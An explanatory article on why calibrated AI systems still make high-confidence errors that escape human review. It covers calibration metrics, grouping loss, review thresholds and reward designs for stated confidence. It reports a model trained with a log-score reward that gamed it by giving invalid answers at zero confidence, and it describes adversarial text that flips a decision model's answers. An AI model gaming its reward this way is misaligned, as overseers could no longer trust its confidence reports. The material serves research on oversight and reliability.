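# High-confidence errors that remain after AI systems are trained to be calibrated

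## What calibration promises and which errors it leaves

Many AI systems give each output a confidence, a number that estimates the chance that the output is right. A language model can state this number in words, an engineer can read it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, or an observer can infer it by asking the same question several times and counting how often the same answer comes back. People and software then act on the number. For example, a help desk program might forward a message to the billing department when its confidence that the message belongs there is at least 0.95, and leave the rest for a clerk to read. This cutoff, here 0.95, is the review threshold.

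A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the outputs it gives 90% confidence are right. Developers can train for this, usually with a reward based on a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated probability is the true one. Even if the training succeeds completely, errors remain, because one in ten outputs with 90% confidence is still wrong. A high-confidence error is one whose confidence is at or above the review threshold, so it takes effect without anyone checking it.

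Much of the evidence on systems trained this way comes from typed decision models. The caller supplies text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 and trained with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Laya, a model with public weights, was trained with a reward made of proper scoring rules.

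### Measuring confidence

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of Jev and Laya, defines calibration as P(right | C = c) = c, where C is the model's confidence in the answer it picks. Under this definition, answers given at confidence 0.98 must, as a group, be right 98% of the time, but the definition doesn't determine which of them are right.

The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the outputs into bands of confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of outputs in it:

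ECE = Σ (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

If half the outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have 0.70 and are right 72% of the time, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.03. Real systems have ECEs of about this size. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 of Jev's answers to multiple-choice questions from 22 datasets. *General Decision Models* (2026), a benchmark covering 36 datasets, reports an ECE of 0.053 for Jev, 0.015 for the best-calibrated large decision model, and 0.078 for GLM-5.3-Flash, a generative language model of similar accuracy. It also reports that the strongest decision models are better calibrated than every generative model tested.

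A model can have a low ECE and still be wrong often. Intern-Decision-2B, a small model in the same benchmark, had an ECE of 0.021 but was right on only 56% of the questions. A low ECE also does not guarantee that confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right on 92.4% of its outputs and gives each a confidence of 0.924 is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could select the outputs more likely to be wrong for review.

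A threshold depends on discrimination, the extent to which right outputs have higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Brom found values between 0.80 and 0.96 for the versions of Jev and Laya, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, though some wrong answers still had higher confidence than some right ones.

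### The arithmetic of accepted errors

Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated. An output with confidence c is then wrong with probability 1 − c, so accepting it adds 1 − c to the expected number of errors. Expectations add up whether or not the errors are independent of each other, and therefore

expected accepted errors = Σ (1 − c), summed over all accepted outputs.

The sum is zero only if every accepted output has a confidence of exactly 1. Clustered errors can make the actual number of errors vary widely around this sum from week to week, but they do not change the sum.

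In a hypothetical set of 100,000 outputs, the system accepts 80,000 and people review the other 20,000. The average confidence is 0.98 for the accepted outputs and 0.70 for the reviewed ones.

| | Outputs | Average confidence | Expected errors | Errors left after perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80,000 | 0.98 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Reviewed | 20,000 | 0.70 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.924 | 7,600 | 1,600 |

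Review removes 6,000 errors and raises accuracy from 92.4% to 98.4%. All 1,600 remaining errors are high-confidence errors, which made up only 21% of errors before review. Even if reviewers miss one in ten of the errors in the outputs they read, high-confidence errors make up 73% of the 2,200 that remain. A higher threshold would catch some of the 1,600, but reviewers would have to read more outputs for each error they found. They read about three outputs per error at a confidence of 0.70, and fifty at 0.98.

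Brom's measurements show the same pattern. On 1,000 short requests in Portuguese, Jev had to pick what the user wanted from five options, and it was wrong on 53. With a review threshold of 0.97, a deployer would have accepted 819 answers containing 6 errors and reviewed 181 containing the other 47. Raising the threshold to 1.00 would still have left four errors among 728 accepted answers. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, so "1.00" covers anything from 0.995 up. A calibrated system could be expected to make up to 3.6 errors on 728 such answers, so four errors are no sign of bad calibration.

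With counts this small, the answer key needs careful checking. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes how exact-match scoring rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". Correcting a handful of such cases raised the measured accuracy of two language models by three and four points. A confident right answer that the key marks as wrong looks the same as a high-confidence error, so reviewing a model's confident errors may also reveal mistakes in the test.

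### An average over different kinds of input

The 1,600 errors among the 80,000 accepted outputs may not be evenly spread. Suppose the system gives all 80,000 a confidence of 0.98, but 76,000 are of a familiar kind that is wrong 0.1% of the time and 4,000 are of another kind that is wrong 38.1% of the time. The familiar kind contributes 76 errors and the other kind 1,524, for a total of 1,600. The confidence band is still perfectly calibrated, because 98% of its outputs are correct.

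Yet 5% of the accepted outputs now hold 95% of the accepted errors. Nobody reads these 4,000 outputs, although they contain 38 errors per hundred, compared with 30 per hundred among the doubtful outputs.

The name for this gap is grouping loss. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, define it as the loss that arises when a model gives the same score to cases whose true probabilities differ. They had introduced the term in earlier work, and in this paper they show where it belongs in the total. The expected value of any proper scoring rule, counted as a loss, splits into

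- calibration loss, from the difference between the score and the actual frequency among cases with that score;
- grouping loss, from the difference between that frequency and the true probability of each case;
- irreducible loss, from whatever the input leaves undetermined, which even the best possible model would incur.

In one of their worked cases, a model gives four inputs a score of 0.9. Three of the four turn out positive, so the calibrated score is 0.75. But the features of two inputs fully determine that they are positive, so their true probability is 1, while the true probability for the other two is 0.5. Correcting 0.9 to 0.75 removes the calibration loss, but the new score is too low for the first two inputs and too high for the other two.

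The same calculation applies to the accepted outputs above. The average loss in the band, measured by squared error on whether an output is right, is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and none of it is calibration loss. If the outputs within each kind are all alike, 0.0127 is irreducible and 0.0069, about a third of the total, is grouping loss.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. Among the people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6, everyone in one half might have cancer, but only 20% of the other half. They also built the first estimator of grouping loss for ordinary neural networks. It uses the network's internal features to split the cases at one level of confidence into regions, then compares accuracy between the regions. It misses differences within a region, so the result is a lower bound. They tested 15 image classifiers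 that had no special training for calibration and found little or no grouping loss on the standard test images, but a substantial amount for most of the networks on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. A language model that sorted questions by topic had no detectable grouping loss on topics from its training, but a clear amount on new ones.

They then recalibrated the networks, and the grouping loss remained. Any correction based only on confidence must leave it in place, because a correction that lowers 0.98 to 0.95 does so for both the 76,000 and the 4,000.

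Calibration training does not reliably remove the problem either. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev to detect misbehaviour in other language models on 44 benchmarks. Its ECE was 0.047 when all the answers were pooled, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168, more than twice the 0.074 they give as the null value. This was mainly because Jev's average probability did not match the rate of misbehaviour in each benchmark. In Brom's audit, a correction brought the multilingual version of Laya's overall ECE in Portuguese down to 0.045, but its ECE on requests about dates and times was still 0.312. ECE runs high in small samples, which explains some of that difference but hardly all of it.

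Evidence from *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, suggests that deployers should look for such groups among tasks before languages. On the same items, the gap between Zuse's confidence and its accuracy varied across languages by little more than sampling noise. The gap varied more between tasks, and the paper concludes that the model should be recalibrated for each new task. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list. However, someone has to write that list, and the 4,000 bad outputs in the example may not share any feature that anyone has thought to include.

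### The case for reviewing doubtful outputs first

It still makes sense to review the lowest-confidence outputs first. Suppose that each review takes the same time, all errors are equally harmful, and confidence equals the true chance of being right for every kind of input. The expected number of errors found is then the sum of 1 − c over the reviewed outputs, where c is each output's confidence. Replacing a reviewed output with an unreviewed one of lower confidence raises that sum, so the best order is from lowest confidence to highest. At sixty reviews an hour, a reviewer in the example finds 18 errors an hour among the doubtful outputs and 1.2 among the accepted ones.

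In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves a version for a system that must accept a fixed share of its inputs. Error on the accepted inputs is lowest when the system accepts those with the lowest risk, choosing at random among ties at the cutoff. This rule uses the true risk of each input. Confidence can substitute for that risk only to the extent that the two agree on each input, and calibration alone does not guarantee that agreement.

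Costs settle where the threshold should go. Accepting an output with confidence c costs (1 − c) × (cost of an error), on average, and sending it to review costs one review. Setting the two equal gives Brom's formula:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.90, and if it costs as much as a hundred, the threshold is 0.99. A deployer who follows the formula therefore deliberately lets some errors through, because finding them would cost more than the errors themselves.

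The practice works reasonably well on real tasks. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the half of the answers on which Jev was most confident, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on a set of banking queries and from 81.5% to 98.2% on sorting texts by topic in 205 languages. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 early papers on such models and repeatedly found systems that accept answers above a confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. Some of these papers use the probabilities to estimate how much human review is needed. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, had Jev code police reports of road crashes and calculated how many of the flagged records a person would have to read to reach a target precision. They first checked Jev's probabilities against 2,416 human judgments and found that the raw probabilities overstated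 how common the coded events were. Recalibration cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Rafe and Das point out that injury researchers had been sending low-confidence codes to human coders for years without measuring whether the confidence was calibrated.

Checking the riskiest outputs catches fewer errors when the risk ranking is less accurate. For machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) estimates that checking the riskiest 20% of passages would catch 40% of the major errors, twice as many as checking a random 20%. Checking the riskiest 40% would catch 63%, which would still miss over a third of the major errors. The ranking came from a separate risk score, and a panel of language models judged which translations were wrong.

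### Where that order breaks down

Errors rarely do equal harm. A reviewer should minimise the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, and ranking outputs by this product can give a quite different order from ranking them by confidence. A 1% chance of an error that does 1,000 units of harm deserves more attention than a 30% chance of one that does 10. A deployer who knows in advance how harmful each error would be can account for this by setting a separate threshold for each type of decision.

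Hidden groups are harder to repair because confidence scores don't reveal them. In the example, if the doubtful outputs all have an error rate near 30%, a reviewer would find the most errors in the first 4,000 readings by starting with the group whose error rate is 38.1%. Ranking by confidence puts that group after all 20,000 doubtful outputs.

A system's calibration depends on the inputs it is measured on, so it can fail when the inputs change. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right, then applied it to versions of the same requests in 51 other locales. The target held in 8 of them. Ordinary typing mistakes were also enough to make a threshold miss a target it had met on clean text. Even when the inputs don't change, a threshold that only just meets its target on a test sample is unreliable. Where the target was hard to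 meet, the simplest way of picking a threshold missed it in 39% to 53% of simulated trials.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, explain how a change in inputs can lead a model to make similar errors with high confidence. A classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to go by colour, which separates the training pictures perfectly. It will then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. They call such errors unknown unknowns, and errors made with low confidence known unknowns. Methods that refer the model's least certain cases to a person will find the known unknowns but miss errors like the mislabelled white dogs.

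An adversary can cause more errors by choosing the inputs. The figure of 1,600 errors assumes that the difficult kind of input makes up 5% of the accepted outputs. Someone who learns to recognise that kind can send only those inputs, and 381 of every 1,000 will yield accepted errors, where a confidence of 0.98 would lead the operator to expect 20. An attacker can also cause errors on inputs that the system would otherwise get right. Tang and Zheng report an experiment in which optimised additions to the text, none of which changed the right answer, turned 61.4% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with 2.2% for a neutral addition. After the attack, Jev gave a wrong option a probability of at least 0.7 in 45% of the decisions that had been correct, so a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted all of those errors.

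### How high confidence removes scrutiny twice

An error usually has two chances of being caught, and both depend on the model's stated confidence. The first is inside the system, where engineers often have the model search for a source, work the problem again or decline to answer when its confidence is low. They limit these steps to low-confidence answers because the steps take time and money and are wasted on answers that are already right. At high confidence the model skips them, even when a search would have corrected a wrong answer.

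The overseer has the other chance to catch an error. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, observe that an uncertain error goes to human review, while a nearly certain one passes the filter unseen. The models they studied were not trained for calibration and made many more nearly certain errors than a calibrated model would. A calibrated model's nearly certain errors would escape review in the same way, though, because review depends only on where the confidence falls relative to the threshold.

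When the same confidence score determines whether the model checks its own output and whether a human reviews it, the two layers of defence are not independent, and neither runs on an output that scores above both thresholds. Their failure rates therefore can't simply be multiplied. Two layers that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in a hundred if their misses were independent.

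The second loss also deprives the operator of information. Reviewers record which outputs were right or wrong only for those below the threshold. The operator in the example would therefore learn that the doubtful outputs are wrong 30% of the time, as predicted, but would learn nothing about the accepted ones. Their error rate could rise from 2% to 6% after a change in the inputs, and the daily review figures would look the same. To detect the rise, someone has to audit the accepted outputs by checking a sample against the truth, chosen by a rule that does not depend on confidence alone. At an error rate of 2%, about 49 of every 50 audited outputs will be right.

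## Training a language model to state how sure it is

A typed decision model picks from a fixed list, so its confidence comes with its choice. A language model that reasons at length and then answers in its own words has no such list, so its developers can have it state its confidence as a number after each answer. They can then reward it when these numbers match how often it is right.

Ordinary reasoning training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. This does not penalize guessing, and models trained this way tend to state high confidence in nearly every answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) made the reward also depend on the model's stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

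### The reward, step by step

The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the key and records z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

z − (q − z)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that began in weather forecasting. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

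| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

For each question, the training procedure samples 32 responses and shifts the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Over many questions this should raise the expected reward. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

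p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best number to state is p, the true chance that the answer is right. A model that states p earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results as one theorem.

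Once the model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so a chance p between 0 and 1 only makes sense relative to the information the model can use. It is the share of right answers among all those the model cannot tell apart from this one.

### Why the penalty needs a limit

The reward has to include a term for correct answers. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and it was perfectly calibrated because those answers were all wrong.

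Adding a point for each right answer prevents this with the Brier score, but not with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q). With one point for a right answer, a model that states its true chance can expect

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If p is the model's chance of answering correctly, the average reward for an honest attempt is zero at p = 0, falls to −0.31 at p = 0.27, and returns to zero at about p = 0.65. On a question the model would get right half the time, an honest attempt loses 0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, loses nothing.

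With the logarithmic score, the penalty at an honest confidence of p is log((1 − p)/p) larger for a right answer than for a wrong one. This difference grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for right answers can always offset it. With the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is always enough.

Damani and colleagues built a guessing game to test whether a model would exploit this loophole. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. When trained with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its ECE was 0.00. When trained with the Brier score, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The log score did not cause this collapse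 on ordinary factual questions, where it gave an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier score.

### A weak pull at the top of the scale

The Brier score has its own weakness. Stating q when the true chance is p lowers the expected reward by (q − p)², wherever the two numbers lie on the scale. A model that states 0.99 when the true chance is 0.95 therefore loses only 0.04² = 0.0016 from an expected reward of about 0.90, but an operator who accepts 10,000 such answers will get about 500 errors instead of the expected 100.

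The squared penalty depends on the difference between the stated and true probabilities, but an operator who accepts answers unread cares about the ratio between the real error rate and the stated one. Stating 0.99 when the truth is 0.95 adds a penalty of only 0.0016, even though errors are five times as common as stated. The penalty is 25 times as large, at 0.04, for stating 0.70 when the truth is 0.50, although errors are then only 1.7 times as common as stated.

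Chance makes the signal even harder to detect. In 19 cases out of 20 the answer is right, and stating 0.99 scores 0.0024 higher than stating 0.95. In the other case the answer is wrong, and stating 0.99 scores 0.0776 lower. Even if a trainer could score the same answers at both confidence levels, it would take about 475 answers for the average difference to reach two standard errors. The overstatement also barely raises ECE, adding 0.004 if it affects a tenth of a model's answers.

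The log score discourages overconfidence much more strongly at the top of the scale. Under it, stating 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95 lowers the expected score by 0.041, about half the loss from stating 0.70 when the true probability is 0.50. A trainer could keep some of this advantage by limiting q to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, which caps the penalty, and raising the bonus for a right answer to about 4.6 points to offset the largest penalty. The theorem applies to any bounded score of this kind.

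### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often lacked the information needed to answer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with the right-or-wrong reward and asked it to state its confidence afterwards. They tested both models on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

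| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the reward improved calibration, as the derivation predicts, but lowered accuracy by about one point. The ordinary model gave almost all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and these values did not help at all in telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

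Discrimination improved much less than calibration. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69, which means a wrong answer still ranked above a right one in about 31% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 that a model with the same accuracy would have scored by stating 0.62 for every question. The average probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, although its ECE was 0.36. This suggests that on familiar questions, the ordinary model's probabilities already contained much of the information about which answers were right, but were badly calibrated.

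The results for mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward, at nearly equal accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the ordinary reward. RLCR improved calibration less with the newer Qwen3-8B, reducing ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC was 0.58.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is high enough to allow many confident errors, and some of them can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence attached to each different answer. On unfamiliar question sets, the total often exceeded 1, even though at most one of those answers can be right. If a model gives 0.9 to each of two conflicting answers, at least one of them is a high-confidence error under any threshold up to 0.9.

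A badly calibrated model can also look well calibrated on a single data set. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the ordinary model, which always states a confidence between 85% and 100%, appeared well calibrated by coincidence.

### The errors that stayed confident

An operator needs to know what happens in the top band of confidence, and a second experiment gives counts for it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, paid 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward written out case by case. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on factual questions. Accuracy barely moved, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while average confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40 and ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. The wrong answers moved down the scale:

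| Confidence of the wrong answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 1,482 (88.6%) | 63 (3.9%) |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 63 (3.8%) | 500 (31.0%) |
| 0.5 or below | 127 (7.6%) | 1,048 (65.1%) |
| All wrong answers | 1,672 | 1,611 |

The paper describes the top row as strongly overconfident errors and gives two accounts of how they were classified. In one, the test was a cut-off of 0.7 in stated confidence. In the other, a language model judged the reasoning for signs of hesitation and ignored the stated number. The counts show that the cut-off was used, because 63 of 1,611 is the published 3.9%, and the count for the broader class of errors above 0.5 also matches its published share. The fall from 88.6% to 3.9% is therefore a fall in stated confidence, and is not evidence that the reasoning became more hesitant.

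Guo and colleagues measured how often confident answers are wrong by sampling repeated answers to 500 questions. An operator can't work this out from the share of errors made with high confidence, because it also depends on how many confident answers are right. The trained model gave 57 of the questions a confidence of 0.9, and about 22% of its answers to them were wrong, more than twice the 10% that 0.9 implies. With only 57 questions, the true figure could be about 11 percentage points higher or lower. Before training, answers with a confidence of 0.7 or more had been wrong 76% of the time, so the improvement was very large, but the top confidence band was still not calibrated.

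The model never stated a confidence above 0.9, so an operator who needed 99% reliability and set the threshold at 0.99 would have accepted no answers. The trained model stated only a few different values. With the same reward but confidence written in whole numbers instead of decimals, 25.5% of wrong answers on one test had confidence above one half, compared with 3.0% for decimals.

About three-quarters of the 63 confident errors came from one of the five test sets, 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions link facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model's average confidence was 16 points above its accuracy on that set, but 21 points below on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Pooling results can hide such gaps, as it did for Jev. When ECE was calculated separately for each of the five sets, it averaged 0.119, more than twice the pooled figure.

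In one of the surviving errors, the model was asked whether two films, *Je suis né d'une cigogne* and *La chair de l'orchidée*, came from the same country. It placed the first in France and the second in Belgium, concluded that the answer was no, and stated 0.9 confidence. Both are French productions. The model's reasoning was valid, and its only mistake was a false fact that it stated as plainly as the true one.

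Guo and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, temperature scaling, which adjusts the untrained model's confidence with a formula fitted afterwards. It reduced ECE on 500 questions from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69.4% of wrong answers still had confidence above 0.5, compared with 3.2% after training with the reward. Fine-tuning the model to copy suitable confidence values reduced the share to between 7% and 9%, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly. The reward seems to have changed which answers get high confidence, which a fixed rescaling cannot do.

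### A warning word instead of a number

The same researchers also trained a model to write a fixed warning word in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step looked unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without the warning and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer scored -2 without the warning and 0 with it.

With these four reward values, an answer that has probability p of being correct has an expected reward of 5p − 2(1 − p) without a warning and 3.5p with one. Leaving out the warning gives the higher expected reward whenever p is above 4/7, or about 57%. A perfectly trained model would therefore give no warning on an answer with a 40% chance of being wrong.

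The results fit this calculation. In one test on 1,100 questions, 42.3% of the answers carried no warning, and about a third of those were wrong. In an example from the paper, the model was asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point. It answered "golf" without a warning, but the correct answer is water polo. Still, 73% of wrong answers did carry a warning. An operator who treats an answer without a warning as reliable is relying on a threshold chosen by whoever wrote the reward. If the model stated its confidence as a number, operators could choose their own threshold.

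### One number for everything

The original results were weakest on unfamiliar questions, which Lee and Lee (2026) examined more closely in *RL-ARC*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on mathematics problems and tested it on a wider range of question sets. On the unfamiliar sets, ECE averaged 0.20 and AUROC 0.54, which is close to chance. Comparing RLCR with an imaginary model that states 0.65 confidence in every answer suggests why. Both columns of Brier scores below assume the same accuracy.

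| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at a constant 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Big-Math (source of the training problems) | 66% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 60% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
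| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 7% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The match is close on every set. The model was well calibrated on Big-Math because its accuracy there was about 0.65. It gave much the same confidence on school exercises, where this was too low, and on competition problems, where it was far too high. Its confidence varied somewhat from answer to answer, and Lee and Lee observe that it still gave many answers to unfamiliar questions high confidence. But the variation had little to do with which answers were right. Damani and colleagues' own models did better, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68 on unfamiliar sets, so the result is not inevitable, but it shows that a model can get most of the calibration reward by learning its average accuracy.

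RL-ARC, the paper's proposed method, trains the model to state two numbers, its confidence in its answer (a) and its confidence in its reasoning (r). The reward starts from the RLCR reward for a and subtracts 0.4(a − r)² when the answer is right and 0.15r² when it is wrong. This is meant to keep answer confidence high only when the reasoning also seems sound. On the unfamiliar sets, ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54.

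Some of that gain may come from the model stating lower confidence on all questions. With the extra terms, the value of a that earns the most reward is no longer the true chance p. It is about 0.62 when p is 0.65 and about 0.94 when p is 0.95. A small downward shift improves calibration where the model is overconfident and worsens it elsewhere, and the individual results fit this pattern. ECE improved on SimpleQA, from 0.51 to 0.43, and on AIME24, from 0.57 to 0.45. It got worse on Big-Math, from 0.03 to 0.06, and on StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions, from 0.09 to 0.19.

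A control experiment suggests that the shift is only part of the explanation. Lee and Lee randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidence values among the answers, which left the overall spread unchanged. ECE on unfamiliar sets rose from 0.16 to 0.19, so the original values carried some information about their answers. Even the shuffled values had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR's real ones, which scored 0.20.

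The benefit was clearer with the stronger Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar test sets, RL-ARC had an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.66 and 0.22 for RLCR. Among the most confident answers, fewer were wrong with RL-ARC than with RLCR on most of the test sets the researchers show. But after RL-ARC training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13% of SimpleQA questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.45, so its wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones.

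### Scoring answers that are already fixed

The log score gives a model an incentive to answer wrongly only if the model can choose the answer on which it will be scored. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained a model without giving it that choice. They collected right and wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had given to quiz and arithmetic questions, added a question asking whether the answer was correct, and trained the model to predict the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". The usual loss for such training is the log score. The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so the model never has to write a number. For multiple-choice tasks, they used the probabilities of the options.

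They compared this with reinforcement learning that gave one point for a correct verdict, a reward that is not a proper scoring rule. If "Yes" is correct with probability p and the model replies "Yes" with probability q, its expected reward is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in q, so the reward is highest at q = 1 when p is above one half and at q = 0 when p is below it. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

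Xie and colleagues sorted the answers in each test set into tenths by confidence. On TriviaQA, the four most confident tenths after reinforcement learning all had an average confidence of 1.000, and 10.6% of the answers in them were wrong. After training on verdicts, the top four tenths had an average confidence of 0.87, and 8.7% of the answers were wrong. In the top tenth alone, 3.7% were wrong at a confidence of 1.000 after reinforcement learning, and 2.5% were wrong at 0.94 after training on verdicts. Errors among the most confident answers fell only a little, but the model's confidence in those answers dropped from certainty to below their actual accuracy.

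This did not hold on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by subject. The second most confident tenth of predictions had an average confidence of 0.993, which implies an error rate of 0.7%. The actual error rate was 2.5%, more than three times as high, even though the log score heavily penalises this kind of overconfidence.

### What a better number cannot fix

All these methods depend on the model having some internal signal that separates doubtful answers from sound ones. Guo and colleagues compared their model's output before and after training and found that the changes were concentrated in the digits of its stated confidence, while its reasoning was largely unaffected. The model's internal representations at those digits also kept nearly the same structure. They conclude that training sharpened a signal that was already there. This explains how the model could stop assigning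 high confidence to so many errors while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

High-confidence errors can remain after training when a model has no signal that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 answers apart, and 95 of them are right. The confidence that earns the most reward across all 100 is 0.95, so the model also states 0.95 for the five that are wrong. It would earn more by lowering its confidence for only those five, but it doesn't know which they are, and lowering it for all 100 would earn less.

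The training also does not supply missing facts. In a simplified model of one training step, Guo and colleagues prove that the update can only change the probability of lines of reasoning the model could already produce. A missing fact has to come from outside the model, for instance from a search. When they let their trained model search for evidence if its confidence was low, it searched on 48% of questions and gave exactly the expected answer to 41.6%, compared with 28.4% for a system that searched every time. Stated confidence is therefore useful for deciding when to search, but a rule that searches only when confidence is low would not have checked the answer about the two French films. That answer had a confidence of 0.9, the highest value the model gave in the 500-question test.

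## Searching a classifier for its confident mistakes

An error like the one about the French films is found only if someone checks the confident answers. Researchers began searching for such errors around 2011, in classifiers that sorted web pages, reviews and photographs. None of these classifiers were trained to be calibrated, although one later study rescaled their confidence before searching.

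### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), studied software that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and usually nobody reports the ones a classifier lets through. If a classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page it had passed, and would come across about 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged.

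The usual shortcut was to check the pages the classifier was least certain about, which mostly turns up "known unknowns." Attenberg and colleagues took this term, and their term for confident errors, "unknown unknowns," from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary.

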